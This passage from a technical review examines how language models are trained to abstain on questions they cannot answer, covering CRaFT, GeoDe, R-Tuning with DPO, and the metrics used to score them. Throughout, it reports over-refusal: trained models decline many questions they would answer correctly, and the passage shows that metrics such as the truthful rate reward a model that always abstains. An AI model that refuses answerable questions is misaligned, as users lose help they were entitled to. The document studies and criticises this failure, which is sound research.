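Any threshold gives opposite labels to some questions that the model represents almost identically. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, call this a "static conflict" and argue that it causes over-refusal. A model that cannot distinguish two such questions internally will tend to treat them the same way, abstaining on both if abstentions are more common in the training data.

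Their measure of this is the conflict rate for similar samples (CRSS). For each question, they take the vector of numbers in the model's last hidden layer, called its representation. They then compare each unknown question with every known one by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction:

$$\text{CRSS}=\frac{1}{|D_{\text{unknown}}|}\sum_{x_i\in D_{\text{unknown}}}\mathbb{1}\Big[\max_{x_j\in D_{\text{known}}}\cos(h_i,h_j)>\tau\Big]$$

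Here $h_i$ is the representation of question $x_i$, and $\tau$ is a similarity cut-off, which Zhu and colleagues set at 0.97. If 300 of 1,000 unknown questions have a known neighbour above the cut-off, the conflict rate is 0.3. They found substantial conflict rates across combinations of models and datasets when labelling questions by correctness alone.

The conflict rate can be high even when the labels are correct, since a model may know the capital of one country but not another while representing the two questions similarly. The rate also tends to rise with the number of known questions, because a larger set is more likely to contain a close neighbour, so rates can be compared fairly only between training sets of similar size.

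### Selecting by certainty

Zhu and colleagues' remedy, CRaFT ("Certainty Represented Knowledge Flow for Refusal-Aware Instruction Tuning"), uses certainty as well as correctness to select training questions. They argue that certainty changes more smoothly than correctness as the representation changes. For a multiple-choice question, the model turns its representation $h$ into a probability for each option:

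$$p_i=\frac{e^{W_i\cdot h+b_i}}{\sum_j e^{W_j\cdot h+b_j}}$$

where $W_i$ and $b_i$ are learned weights. According to Zhu and colleagues, a small change in $h$ can abruptly change the predicted option and make the probability of the correct one jump. The entropy of these probabilities changes only slightly.

Their argument about correctness is wrong as stated, because this formula is smooth and they calculate its gradient themselves. The jump comes from turning the probability into a yes-or-no label. Suppose the correct option has a probability of 0.51 and the only alternative has 0.49. A tiny change in $h$ that swaps these numbers makes the model prefer the wrong answer, which flips the label. But the probability of the correct option falls by only 0.02, and the entropy is 0.693 nats before and after. A yes-or-no cut-off on certainty would produce the same kind of jump, so any benefit must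 come from leaving a gap between the two groups.

CRaFT creates such a gap. For multiple-choice questions, correctness is the probability of the right option and certainty is the negative of the entropy. For open-ended questions, Zhu and colleagues draw ten answers at temperature 1 and use sampled accuracy for correctness. For certainty, a separate model turns each answer $a_j$ into a vector $E(a_j)$ that represents its meaning, and they average the similarity over all pairs of different answers:

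$$\text{certainty}(x)=\frac{1}{K(K-1)}\sum_{j\neq k}\cos\big(E(a_j),E(a_k)\big)$$

CRaFT first uses a correctness threshold to divide the questions into known and unknown. It then keeps the known questions with the highest certainty and the unknown questions with the lowest, using one known question for every four unknown ones. This gives 5,000 questions for multiple-choice training and 10,000 for open-ended training. CRaFT also includes a filter for questions that the model may learn to answer during training.

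Selection by certainty reduced the conflict rate substantially on MMLU and less on TriviaQA. It improved the trained models in three of four tests on the same kinds of questions as the training data. The exception was LLaMA3-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA. On a measure that rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones, it scored 12.8 with selection by certainty and 18.8 with labels based on correctness alone.

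The method also works poorly for questions on which a model repeats the same mistake every time. Because CRaFT selects the least certain unknown questions, it would include these last. The model then gets little or no practice at abstaining on them, even though comparison with the answer key already shows that its answers are wrong.

### Options for the middle band

Keeping every question is simplest, but it includes questions near the threshold, whose labels are close to random. If two questions both have a true accuracy of 0.5 and the threshold is five correct answers out of ten, they get opposite labels 47% of the time. Across many questions, the share labelled known still rises with true accuracy, so the model can learn the trend.

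Dropping the middle band removes most of this noise. An and colleagues tested a version of R-Tuning that kept only questions the model answered correctly all ten times or wrongly all ten times. A question with a true accuracy of 0.5 has a 0.2% chance of passing this filter. Unlike selection by certainty, the filter keeps questions to which the model always gives the same wrong answer and labels them unknown. But it also discards about 65% of questions with a true accuracy of 0.9.

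A third option is to keep the middle band but give it less weight. The cost calculation suggests a natural weight, which is the difference in expected cost between answering and abstaining:

$$w(x)=\big|\,r(1-p)-1\,\big|$$

With $r=2$, the threshold is 0.5. A question with five correct answers out of ten gets a weight of 0, one with seven gets 0.4 and one with ten gets 1. Multiplying each pair's loss by this weight would reduce the influence of the noisiest labels. Low weights would also suit pairs near the threshold because a wrong label does little direct harm there, where answering and abstaining are about equally good. Neither Zhu and colleagues nor An and colleagues tested weighting.

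### Separating questions by their representations

An and colleagues' method, GeoDe ("Geometric Denoising"), instead uses the model's representations to decide which questions to drop. They call the region where known and unknown questions overlap the "gray zone" and attribute some of the overlap to lucky guesses and to answers marked wrong because of their format.

They began by having the model answer 10,000 TriviaQA questions and checking the answers. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a representation $h$ whether the answer is correct. The probe learns a vector of weights $w$ and a constant $b$, which define a flat boundary (a hyperplane) between the two groups. The signed distance of a question from this boundary is

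$$d(h)=\frac{w\cdot h+b}{\lVert w\rVert}.$$

A positive distance means the probe predicts a correct answer, and a larger distance in either direction means the probe is more confident. An and colleagues calculated the distance for the remaining training questions, about 77,600, and kept the 25% farthest from the boundary. They labelled a question known if its distance was positive and unknown if it was negative. They then trained the model with SFT, using the reference answer as the target for known questions and "I don't know" for unknown ones.

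They tested two versions. One takes the representation at the last token of the question, before the model has answered. The other takes it at the end of the model's greedy answer, so it requires generating one answer per question.

When An and colleagues sorted the questions into ten equal groups by distance, the probe's accuracy rose steadily from the nearest group to the farthest. In the nearest group, its AUROC was below 0.6, little better than guessing.

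The main results use a reliability score, which is the harmonic mean of two F1 scores, one for correct answers to known questions and one for abstentions on unknown questions. Each F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. A model therefore can't get a high reliability score by always answering or always abstaining. The models were trained only on TriviaQA, so NQ tests how well the training transfers. An and colleagues reported results with the all-or-none filter only for Qwen3-8B.

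| How they chose and labelled training questions | Llama3-8B, TriviaQA | Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | Llama3-8B, NQ | Qwen3-8B, NQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness labels, random questions (R-Tuning) | 74.4 | 75.0 | 58.7 | 58.7 |
| Probe labels, random questions | 75.7 | 73.3 | 62.5 | 59.4 |
| Only questions with ten right or ten wrong answers | – | 76.2 | – | 60.0 |
| GeoDe, representation of the question | 77.1 | 77.6 | 64.0 | 61.6 |
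| GeoDe, representation after the answer | 76.7 | 75.6 | 63.3 | 60.0 |

GeoDe outperformed R-Tuning in every column, by 0.6 to 5.3 points. Its question version differs from the row for random questions and probe labels only in selection, which added 1.4 points on TriviaQA for Llama and 4.3 for Qwen. On SimpleQA, where the original Llama model answered only 6.8% of questions correctly, the question version scored 30.7, against 25.4 for R-Tuning.

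The all-or-none filter did nearly as well as GeoDe, though An and colleagues describe it as inferior. The filter scored higher than the version of GeoDe that uses the answer on TriviaQA (76.2 to 75.6) and tied with it on NQ. Only the version that uses the question beat the filter on both datasets. That version's clearer advantage is that it takes less compute. Once its probe is trained, it needs only one pass through the model per question, whereas the filter needs ten sampled answers.

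An and colleagues also trained models on different quarters of the data, divided by distance from the boundary. With the question version and Qwen3-8B, the model trained on the farthest quarter scored 77.6 on TriviaQA, compared with 74.6 for a middle quarter and 73.2 for the nearest. This order supports the idea that questions near the boundary are less useful. But training on the nearest quarter lowered the score by only 4.4 points compared with the farthest, and the resulting model was about as good as one trained on random questions with probe labels.

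Selecting too strictly did more harm than selecting too loosely. When An and colleagues kept only 6.25% of the questions, the score fell to 68.1, compared with 75.4 when they kept 75%. They attribute the drop to a lack of training data. The 25% setting was best on TriviaQA, but 12.5% was better on SciQ. The comparison used the same test questions as the main results, so if it guided the choice of setting, the score of 77.6 may be slightly too high.

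The advantage held for most smaller models. GeoDe beat R-Tuning on all four question sets with Qwen3-4B and on three of four with Qwen3-1.7B, where it trailed slightly on NQ (53.8 to 54.1). An and colleagues tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters. They also did not use DPO, so the benefit for preference pairs remains untested.

Distance from the boundary also measures the probe's confidence, which may be misplaced. A mistake that the model repeats confidently could lie far on the known side and pass the filter with the wrong label. SFT would then train the model to give the reference answer, even if the model had never learned it. A script that builds preference pairs from the model's own answers might find no correct answer to mark as chosen.

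### When hard cases leave training but remain in use

A designer can remove questions that are neither clearly known nor clearly unknown from the training data, but users will still ask them. Many different boundaries between known and unknown fit the remaining data equally well, so the designer has less control over where the model starts to abstain, and therefore over the implied penalty for a wrong answer. The proportions of known and unknown examples may determine the boundary instead.

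An and colleagues included hard cases in their test questions, so GeoDe's higher scores show that removing such cases from training can improve overall performance. However, the scores combine easy and hard questions, so they don't show whether the model improved on questions like those removed. Tests on unanswerable questions suggest that the benefit may be uneven. With Qwen3-8B, the question version of GeoDe abstained on 94.5% of questions about invented entities, compared with 78.2% for R-Tuning. On questions about familiar things that contain a false premise, the two methods had nearly the same abstention rate, 67.6% for GeoDe and 67.5% for R-Tuning.

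An and colleagues also tested questions accompanied by a passage that contained the answer. Before training, the model answered 71.2% correctly and 28.8% incorrectly. After training with the answer version of GeoDe, it answered 55.8% correctly and 9.2% incorrectly, and abstained on the other 35%. This is an improvement if a wrong answer is at least 1.8 times as bad as an abstention. R-Tuning answered more questions incorrectly (11.8%) but abstained on fewer (27.2%), so GeoDe is better only if a wrong answer is more than three times as bad. GeoDe has the higher reliability score either way, at 69.3 against 63.7.

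Two errors by Qwen3-8B show how a question can move into the middle band as passages are added to the prompt. When the model received only the question "Who was Anakin Skywalker?", the probe gave it a 98% chance of answering correctly. The estimate fell to 95% after a passage containing the expected answer, Darth Vader, and to 59% after a second passage about the actor Jake Lloyd, who played the character. The model answered "Jake Lloyd". On a question about the origin of Latin, the estimate started at 61%, fell to 46% after the useful passage and rose to 72% after an irrelevant one, and the model again answered incorrectly.

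## How are the basic pairs built, and what did training on them achieve?

Cheng and colleagues appear to have run the first experiment with "I don't know" pairs. They labelled every TriviaQA training question, even when the model's answers to it were mixed, and trained Llama-2-7b-chat on the resulting data. Researchers were still using their recipe as a baseline in 2026.

### Building the pairs

Cheng and colleagues set aside a tenth of TriviaQA's training questions for validation, which left about 78,900. Their procedure has six steps:

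1. Draw ten answers to each question from the original chat model at temperature 1, and check whether each contains the reference answer.
2. Label the question known if all ten answers are right and unknown otherwise. The training target for a known question is one of the model's own correct answers. For an unknown question, it is a fixed sentence that places the question beyond the model's knowledge and ends "I am not sure what the answer is".
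3. Train the model with SFT on half of the questions. This warm-up teaches it the abstention sentence, and the resulting model is both the starting point and the reference model for DPO.
4. Draw several new responses from the warmed-up model to each question in the other half.
5. Build the pairs. For a known question, mark a correct response as chosen and the abstention sentence as rejected. For an unknown question, mark the abstention sentence as chosen and a wrong response as rejected.
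6. Train on the pairs once with DPO, with $\beta$ at 0.1.

The loss in the last step has a second term:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log\pi_\theta(y_{w,t}\mid x,y_{w,<t})$$

$y_{w,t}$ is token $t$ of the chosen response, $y_{w,<t}$ is the sequence of tokens before it, and $N$ is the response's length. Cheng and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.01. They added the term because a model trained with DPO alone sometimes failed to produce the abstention sentence correctly.

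Suppose the original model names Canberra as the capital of Australia in nine of ten samples. The question is labeled "unknown" because not all the samples are correct. If the warmed-up model then answers "Canberra" three times and "Sydney" once, only "Sydney" can be the rejected response, and the pair teaches the model to abstain rather than give that answer. The three correct answers go unused. Wrong answers to known questions also go unused, so every pair compares answering with abstaining, never a right answer with a wrong one.

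### Results on TriviaQA

Cheng and colleagues compared DPO with five other methods. Prompting adds an instruction to reply "I don't know" when the model doesn't know the answer. SFT trains on the whole labelled set. Best-of-ten trains a separate reward model on the preference pairs, then samples ten responses to each test question and returns the highest-scoring one. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, uses the same kind of reward model to score new responses during training. The last method is SFT on data from all the thresholds, with a confidence level in the prompt.

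The table gives percentages of all test questions. "Abstained" counts only abstentions on unknown questions, and the truthful rate is the sum of the two columns before it. The last row gives calculated values for a model that never answers.

| Method | TriviaQA: correct | TriviaQA: abstained | TriviaQA: truthful rate | NQ: correct | NQ: abstained | NQ: truthful rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
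| Prompting | 37.36 | 29.58 | 66.93 | 19.75 | 41.72 | 61.47 |
| SFT | 28.57 | 46.19 | 74.75 | 15.93 | 53.99 | 69.92 |
| DPO | 39.30 | 38.59 | 77.89 | 20.91 | 45.60 | 66.51 |
| Best-of-ten | 38.37 | 40.59 | 78.96 | 20.55 | 47.40 | 67.95 |
| PPO | 35.90 | 40.57 | 76.47 | 23.13 | 42.08 | 65.21 |
| SFT with confidence levels | 27.36 | 48.55 | 75.91 | 15.40 | 56.90 | 72.30 |
| Always abstaining | 0 | 54.95 | 54.95 | 0 | 75.35 | 75.35 |

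SFT made the model much more cautious. Compared with prompting, it raised justified abstentions on TriviaQA by almost 17 points but lowered correct answers by about 9. The SFT model abstained on 43% of the questions labeled known (19.24% of all test questions). It answered only 6% of all questions incorrectly.

DPO undid much of this over-refusal. Correct answers rose from 28.57% to 39.30%, while justified abstentions fell from 46.19% to 38.59%, so the truthful rate rose by about 3 points. With 11,313 test questions, the standard error of each truthful rate is about 0.4 points, so the choice of test questions is unlikely to explain the gain. With only one figure per method, we can't tell how much the results would vary between training runs.

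The label counts allow an estimate of how many of the responses not counted as truthful were wrong answers, which the truthful rate does not show. Unknown questions made up 54.95% of the test set. The SFT model answered some of these instead of abstaining, and those answers made up 8.76% of the test set. If all of its wrong answers, 6% of the test set, were to unknown questions, it got about 32% of the unknown questions it answered right. The DPO model answered unknown questions amounting to 16.36% of the test set. If it also got 32% of those right, its wrong answers made up about 11% of the test set, nearly twice the SFT figure.

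By this estimate, moving from SFT to DPO raised correct answers by about 10.7 points and wrong answers by about 5.2 points. The change is worthwhile if a wrong answer is less than about three times as bad as an abstention, or less than about twice as bad if the DPO model got every unknown question wrong.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of DPO. The SFT model trained on all the labelled questions, whereas the DPO model had an SFT warm-up on half and preference training on the other half. The table has no score for the warmed-up model before DPO. Part of the difference could therefore come from the DPO model having less SFT, especially if more SFT makes a model more cautious.

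### A reversal on Natural Questions

Cheng and colleagues tested the same models, without further training, on 3,610 questions from NQ. SFT had a higher truthful rate than DPO on these questions (69.92% to 66.51%), and SFT with confidence levels did best. They attribute the reversal to preference training, which encourages the model to answer more questions.

The model's behaviour changed in a similar way on both question sets. DPO raised the number of correct answers from 63% to 87% of the number of known questions on TriviaQA, and from 65% to 85% on NQ. The share of unknown questions on which the model abstained fell from 84% to 70% on TriviaQA and from 72% to 61% on NQ. The main difference was that unknown questions made up 75% of NQ but only 55% of TriviaQA, so the model's greater tendency to answer did more harm on NQ.

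Reweighting the NQ results to match TriviaQA's mix of labels gives a truthful rate of about 71.5% for DPO and 68.5% for SFT. DPO's 3-point lead is almost the same as its lead on TriviaQA. The calculation is rough, because some correct answers were to questions labelled unknown, but the difference in label mix is enough to explain the reversal.

A third test used ALCUNA, a set of questions about artificial entities that its creators made by altering the attributes of existing ones, so no model can know the answers. With prompting alone, the model abstained on 91.67% of 8,857 questions, and DPO raised this to 98.08%. The prompted model abstained on only 54% of unknown TriviaQA questions. Invented entities are evidently much easier to recognise than gaps in knowledge about real ones, so high scores on ALCUNA are weak evidence of performance on the harder task.

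### The score for never answering

A model that abstained on every question would have a truthful rate equal to the share of unknown questions, which is 54.95% on TriviaQA and 75.35% on NQ. It would beat every trained model in the table on NQ and score 100% on ALCUNA. Cheng and colleagues present their best result, 78.96%, as the share of questions on which the model can tell whether it knows the answer, but a model without this ability could score more than two-thirds as high by always abstaining.

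The problem comes from how the truthful rate scores unknown questions. If the model has a probability $p$ of answering one correctly, answering adds $p$ to its expected score and abstaining adds 1, so abstaining always scores at least as well, even on a question the model gets right nine times in ten. On a known question, abstaining scores 0, the same as a wrong answer. A model therefore gets the highest expected score by reproducing the labels exactly, whether or not the threshold behind them suits the use.

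Zhu and colleagues misread the known share, 45.05%, as the original model's accuracy on TriviaQA. They cite Cheng and colleagues as showing that accuracy fell after SFT from 45.05% to 28.57% on TriviaQA and from 24.65% to 15.93% on NQ. The first number in each pair is actually the share of questions that the original model answered correctly ten times out of ten, which excludes correct answers to questions it sometimes gets wrong. When Zhu and colleagues tested the same chat model, they measured an accuracy of 54.0% on TriviaQA and 29.3% on NQ. Their prompts may have differed, but the loss of correct answers was probably greater than the misread figures suggest.

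### The Truthful Helpfulness Score

Zhu and colleagues proposed a different measure along with CRaFT, their method for selecting training questions. The Truthful Helpfulness Score (THS) compares a trained model with the model it started from. Let $P_c$ and $P_w$ be the shares of correct and wrong answers after training, and let $P_c^0$ and $P_w^0$ be the shares before it. Zhu and colleagues define the score geometrically, as a ratio of areas, but the definition simplifies to

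$$\text{THS}=P_c-P_w\cdot\frac{P_c^0}{P_w^0}.$$

Llama-2-7b-chat initially answered 54.0% of TriviaQA questions correctly and 46.0% incorrectly, a correct-to-incorrect ratio of 1.17. After SFT with labels based on correctness, it answered 41.3% correctly and 18.3% incorrectly and abstained on the rest. Its score was 41.3 − 18.3 × 1.17, or about 20.

The original model scores 54.0 − 46.0 × 1.17, which is zero apart from rounding. A model that always abstains also scores zero, since it gives no correct or wrong answers. Abstaining at random on half the questions also gives zero, because it halves both shares. To score above zero, a model must abstain on a larger proportion of the questions it would get wrong than of those it would get right, or learn to answer more questions correctly.

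Zhu and colleagues illustrate the weakness of older measures with two hypothetical models. Both start with 50 right and 50 wrong answers to 100 questions. After training, both give 30 correct answers and abstain on 40 questions they originally got wrong. The first gives 20 wrong answers and abstains on 10 questions it originally got right. The second gives 15 wrong answers and abstains on 15 questions it originally got right. THS is 10 for the first model and 15 for the second.

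Under Cheng and colleagues' definition, both models have a truthful rate of 70%, because wrong answers and over-refusals count against it equally. Zhu and colleagues list the rates as 80% and 75%, and claim that the metric ranks the models in the wrong order. Those numbers are only possible if each model's 10 wrong answers to questions originally answered correctly count as truthful, and the second model's 5 correct answers to questions originally answered wrongly do not. The truthful rate fails to distinguish the models, but it doesn't favour the worse one.

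THS also makes a hidden choice about the cost of a wrong answer. If the original model answers every question, answering a question with accuracy $p$ raises the expected score when

$$p-(1-p)\frac{P_c^0}{P_w^0}>0,$$

which is the same as $p>P_c^0$. The break-even point is therefore the original model's overall accuracy. For Llama-2-7b-chat, it is 0.54 on TriviaQA and 0.29 on NQ. For LLaMA3-8B-Instruct on ARC-c, a set of science questions, it is 0.81. A wrong answer cancels out about 0.4 correct answers in the second case and 4.1 in the third.

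These penalties depend on how well the original model did, not on how much harm a wrong answer causes. The weaker the original model, the smaller the penalty for a wrong answer. Scores for different starting models or question sets are therefore not directly comparable, and a high score doesn't show that a model is cautious enough for a particular use.

With the starting ratio of 1.17, THS is about 21.5 for SFT on the TriviaQA results of Cheng and colleagues. For DPO, it would be about 26 if the model answered 11% of all questions incorrectly, as estimated above. DPO would score lower than SFT only if that share exceeded 15%. DPO therefore probably still beats SFT when measured by THS, although the starting ratio comes from a different set of experiments.

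### Coverage and risk

Any single score has to give abstention a value relative to right and wrong answers. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) recommend two numbers instead. Coverage is the share of questions the model answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong.

They compare a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right with one that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The second gives more wrong answers (8% of all questions against 0.05%) but also far more correct ones (72% against 4.95%). These figures don't show which model is better at deciding when to abstain, because the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. A fair comparison requires both models to answer the same number of questions.

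On TriviaQA, the SFT model of Cheng and colleagues answered 34.6% of the questions and got 17.4% of those wrong. By the estimate above, the DPO model answered about 50% and got about 22% of those wrong. DPO may have improved the model's judgement or only made it more willing to answer. Researchers could test this by making the SFT model answer about 50% of the questions too, choosing those for which it gives the abstention sentence the lowest probability. If it got more than 22% of those wrong, DPO would have done more than make the model more willing to answer.

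Zhang and colleagues ran this kind of test on R-Tuning, an SFT method that trains on abstention labels. They compared it with training the same starting models only to answer correctly and using a separate confidence estimate to withhold the least certain answers. At the same coverage, this alternative averaged 8.1 percentage points lower risk across three models and three sets of factual questions. They did not test DPO on honesty pairs.

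### Threshold, model size and borrowed labels

Cheng and colleagues also varied the knowledge threshold, model size and the source of the labels. Most of these experiments used SFT, so they test the labels more than the pairs.

As the threshold rose from 0.1 to 1.0, the SFT models gave fewer correct answers but abstained correctly more often, and their truthful rate kept rising. DPO with the loss described above had a truthful rate of 72.39% at a threshold of 0.5 and 77.89% at 1.0. Cheng and colleagues conclude that a high threshold helps a model distinguish what it knows from what it doesn't.

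The truthful rate can't support that conclusion. If the labels on the test questions changed with the threshold, a stricter threshold labeled more of those questions unknown, which would have raised the score even for a model that always abstains. If the test labels kept using a threshold of 1.0, the models trained at 1.0 had an advantage because their training labels matched the test.

The results for model size and label source are easier to judge, because Cheng and colleagues report all four outcomes. The first four measures in the table are percentages of all TriviaQA test questions. Coverage is the sum of correct and wrong answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong.

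| Model and source of labels | Correct | Wrong | Over-refusal | Truthful rate | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat, own labels | 28.57 | 6.00 | 19.24 | 74.75 | 34.6 | 17.4 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat, own labels | 33.92 | 7.20 | 17.45 | 75.35 | 41.1 | 17.5 |
| Llama-2-70b-chat, own labels | 57.78 | 8.66 | 10.78 | 80.55 | 66.4 | 13.0 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral labels | 18.35 | 3.31 | 27.68 | 69.00 | 21.7 | 15.3 |
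| Llama-2-7b-chat, Baichuan labels | 8.85 | 1.71 | 36.37 | 61.92 | 10.6 | 16.2 |

The 70-billion-parameter model answered almost twice as many questions as the smallest model and had a lower error rate on those it answered. This is an improvement no matter how heavily wrong answers are penalized. But it doesn't prove that the larger model is better at estimating whether it can answer correctly, because it can also answer more questions correctly, which would lower its error rate even if its estimates were no better. The 13-billion-parameter model answered somewhat more questions than the smallest one, with about the same error rate.

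These results may also depend on which saved version of each model was tested. For the two smaller models, Cheng and colleagues chose the version that did best on the validation questions. For the largest, they used the last version, because the one with the lowest validation loss abstained on many known questions.

The answer counts and risk with borrowed labels are stronger evidence for using a model's own labels than the truthful rates alone. With the Baichuan labels, the model answered less than a third as many questions as with its own, yet its risk fell only from 17.4% to 16.2%. Its remaining answers should have become more reliable if the larger number of unknown labels in the Mistral and Baichuan data had only made it more selective. Instead, it lost many correct answers with almost no gain in reliability, which suggests that the borrowed labels often taught it to abstain on the wrong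 questions. Grading errors and confidently held mistakes may also have kept the risk from falling much further.

### Later tests on other models

No one appears to have closely repeated the full recipe on a recent chat model. In the nearest attempt, *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (Kusuma, Qorib and Ng, 2026) trained Pythia-12b, an older base model whose training text is public, with SFT, DPO and best-of-ten. It also used different labels, marking a TriviaQA question answerable if a search of that text found a document containing the answer, and unanswerable otherwise.

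Kusuma and colleagues' main score combines precision, the share of the model's answers that are correct, with recall, the share of answerable questions that it answers correctly. DPO scored 40.09 and SFT 39.76. DPO's advantage never exceeded 0.33 points in three training runs. Best-of-ten, which had the highest truthful rate on TriviaQA in the original study, scored only 21.71, compared with 30.78 for prompting. They attribute this to the weakness of the SFT model, which generated the candidate answers and was the starting point for the reward model.

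Judging by their precision and recall, the DPO model abstained on only about three of the 11,266 test questions, while the SFT model abstained on roughly 300. A likely reason is that the training data contained 36,020 answerable questions and only 1,770 unanswerable ones, so the pairs for nearly every question favoured answering. The result shows that these proportions can strongly affect DPO, but it provides little evidence about whether DPO works with the more even labels of the original recipe.

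Kusuma and colleagues also criticise those labels. They report that 94.7% of the questions that fail the ten-out-of-ten test are answerable, and argue that the test measures inconsistent answers rather than missing knowledge. The share of answerable questions in their whole test set is also 94.7%, so failing the test appears almost unrelated to whether the training text contained the answer. The figure may be too high, because a language model judged up to 100 documents per question in the first search, and a single mistaken "yes" was enough to count a question as answerable. The judge agreed with human annotators 82.8% of the time.

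The disagreement is partly about what the label is for. If a training document contained the answer but the model can't reproduce it, better prompting or retrieval might help. Until then, a user who asks will get a wrong answer unless the model abstains. Sampled accuracy is therefore more useful for deciding whether the model should answer now, while searching the training text is more useful for finding knowledge that the model fails to express. *Divide-Then-Align* (2025) applies preference training to systems that retrieve documents.

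Xue and colleagues used DPO as a baseline for UALIGN on two newer models, Llama-3-8B and a Mistral model. On their measure of truthfulness, averaged over three question sets, DPO scored lower than UALIGN on both Llama (39.1 vs. 43.7) and Mistral (37.1 vs. 41.8). But UALIGN also gives the model estimates of its uncertainty and trains it with PPO, so it is unclear from these scores which part of the method made the difference.

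Tests on newer chat models confirm that SFT with labels based on correctness can greatly reduce the number of correct answers. When Zhu and colleagues trained LLaMA3-8B-Instruct this way on TriviaQA, correct answers fell from 66.8% to 45.4% and wrong ones from 33.2% to 13.2%, for a THS of 18.8. On NQ, correct answers fell from 40.3% to 17.2% and wrong ones from 59.7% to 25.6%. The THS there was −0.1, so the trained model did no better than the original would have done by abstaining at random. Giving the original model a prompt that invited it to abstain produced a THS of 5.0.

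Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, found similar losses with a much looser rule. They applied the any-correct rule to 256 answers per training question, so a question that the model answers correctly one time in a hundred had about a 92% chance of counting as known. They then trained two chat models with SFT and tested them on four question sets without access to documents. The averages were:

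| Model | Correct before | Correct after | Wrong before | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 22.7% | 9.8% | 61.4% | 11.3% |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 32.1% | 19.9% | 53.1% | 33.5% |

Qwen lost more than half of its correct answers and Llama more than a third, so a strict threshold can't be the only cause of over-refusal. Wei and colleagues score models by subtracting the share of wrong answers from the share of correct ones, so a model that always abstains scores zero. Training raised Qwen's score from −38.7 to −1.5 and Llama's from −20.9 to −13.6, but both remained below zero. THS, calculated from the same averages, is 5.6 for Qwen and −0.4 for Llama. By that measure, training improved Qwen's choice of questions to answer but not Llama's.

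## What does DPO learn from these pairs?

Cheng and colleagues' DPO model answered more questions than their SFT model, and Kusuma and colleagues' DPO model almost never abstained. The DPO loss helps explain both results. It trains the model to make the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, but it doesn't tie the probability of answering to how often the answer is right.

### One update

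Each update moves the policy's parameters against the gradient of the loss. For a single pair, Rafailov and colleagues give this gradient as

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big],$$

where $m=\Delta_\theta(x,y_w)-\Delta_\theta(x,y_l)$ is the margin, the amount by which training has shifted the log-odds of the chosen response against the rejected one. In words, the update pushes the chosen response up and the rejected response down with the same weight, $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$.

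The weight shrinks as the margin grows, but slowly if $\beta$ is small. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the weight starts at 0.05 and is still 0.027 when the odds have shifted by a factor of 22,000 ($m=10$). Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model could degenerate.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the policy stores a separate score for every response to every question and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax. An update then raises the chosen response's score, lowers the rejected response's score by the same amount and leaves all other scores unchanged. The table shows one update on a known question and one on an unknown question, with an exaggerated change of 0.5 in each score.

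| Question | Response | Role in the pair | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Canada (known) | "Ottawa" | chosen | 70% | 85.9% |
| | "I don't know" | rejected | 28% | 12.6% |
| | "Toronto" | none | 2% | 1.5% |
| Capital of Australia (unknown) | "I don't know" | chosen | 10% | 19.3% |
| | "Sydney" | rejected | 54% | 38.4% |
| | "Canberra" | none | 27% | 31.7% |
| | "Melbourne" | none | 9% | 10.6% |

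On the unknown question, "Sydney" lost almost 16 percentage points, and the abstention gained only 9 of them. The rest went to the other two answers, so "Melbourne" became more likely even though it is not the chosen response in any pair. In this simplified policy, a small update raises the probability of the unpaired responses whenever the rejected response is more likely than the chosen one, and lowers it otherwise. "Melbourne" will therefore start to become less likely once the abstention is more likely than "Sydney".

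### One sentence against thousands of wrong answers

A real network shares its parameters across questions, so learning to abstain carries over to new questions more easily than learning to avoid particular wrong answers. The abstention is the same sentence in every pair. Training on thousands of unknown questions therefore raises the probability of the same tokens, and the network can easily learn to produce them after a new question. Wrong answers differ from question to question, so lowering the probability of "Sydney" for one question does little to stop the model from giving a wrong date for another. Even on the original question, that probability may move to a different wrong city. On questions outside the training set, the model has to avoid wrong answers mainly by becoming more likely to abstain.

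The pairs from known questions lower the probability of the same sentence. When the model represents a known and an unknown question similarly, their updates oppose each other, as in the static conflicts that Zhu and colleagues described.

### The best possible policy

The optimum of the loss shows where these pushes balance. Rafailov and colleagues derived a general relation between preferences and the optimal policy but did not apply it to abstention, so the application derived here is not a published result. Suppose that an answer $a$ beats the abstention $u$ in a fraction $q$ of a question's pairs and loses in the rest. Suppose also that the policy is unconstrained, meaning that it can give any response any probability. If $m$ is now the margin of the answer over the abstention, the average loss is

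$$\mathcal{L}(m)=-q\log\sigma(\beta m)-(1-q)\log\sigma(-\beta m).$$

Its slope is $\beta\,[\sigma(\beta m)-q]$, which is zero when $\sigma(\beta m)=q$, or $m=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. Writing out the margin and taking exponentials gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(a\mid x)}{\pi^*(u\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(u\mid x)}\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Training multiplies the reference model's odds of answering by a factor that depends on $q$ and, very strongly, on $\beta$:

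| Share of pairs that favour the answer | Factor at $\beta=0.1$ | Factor at $\beta=0.5$ | Factor at $\beta=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.017 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 58 | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 4,800 | 5.4 | 2.3 |
| 0.9 | 3.5 billion | 81 | 9 |

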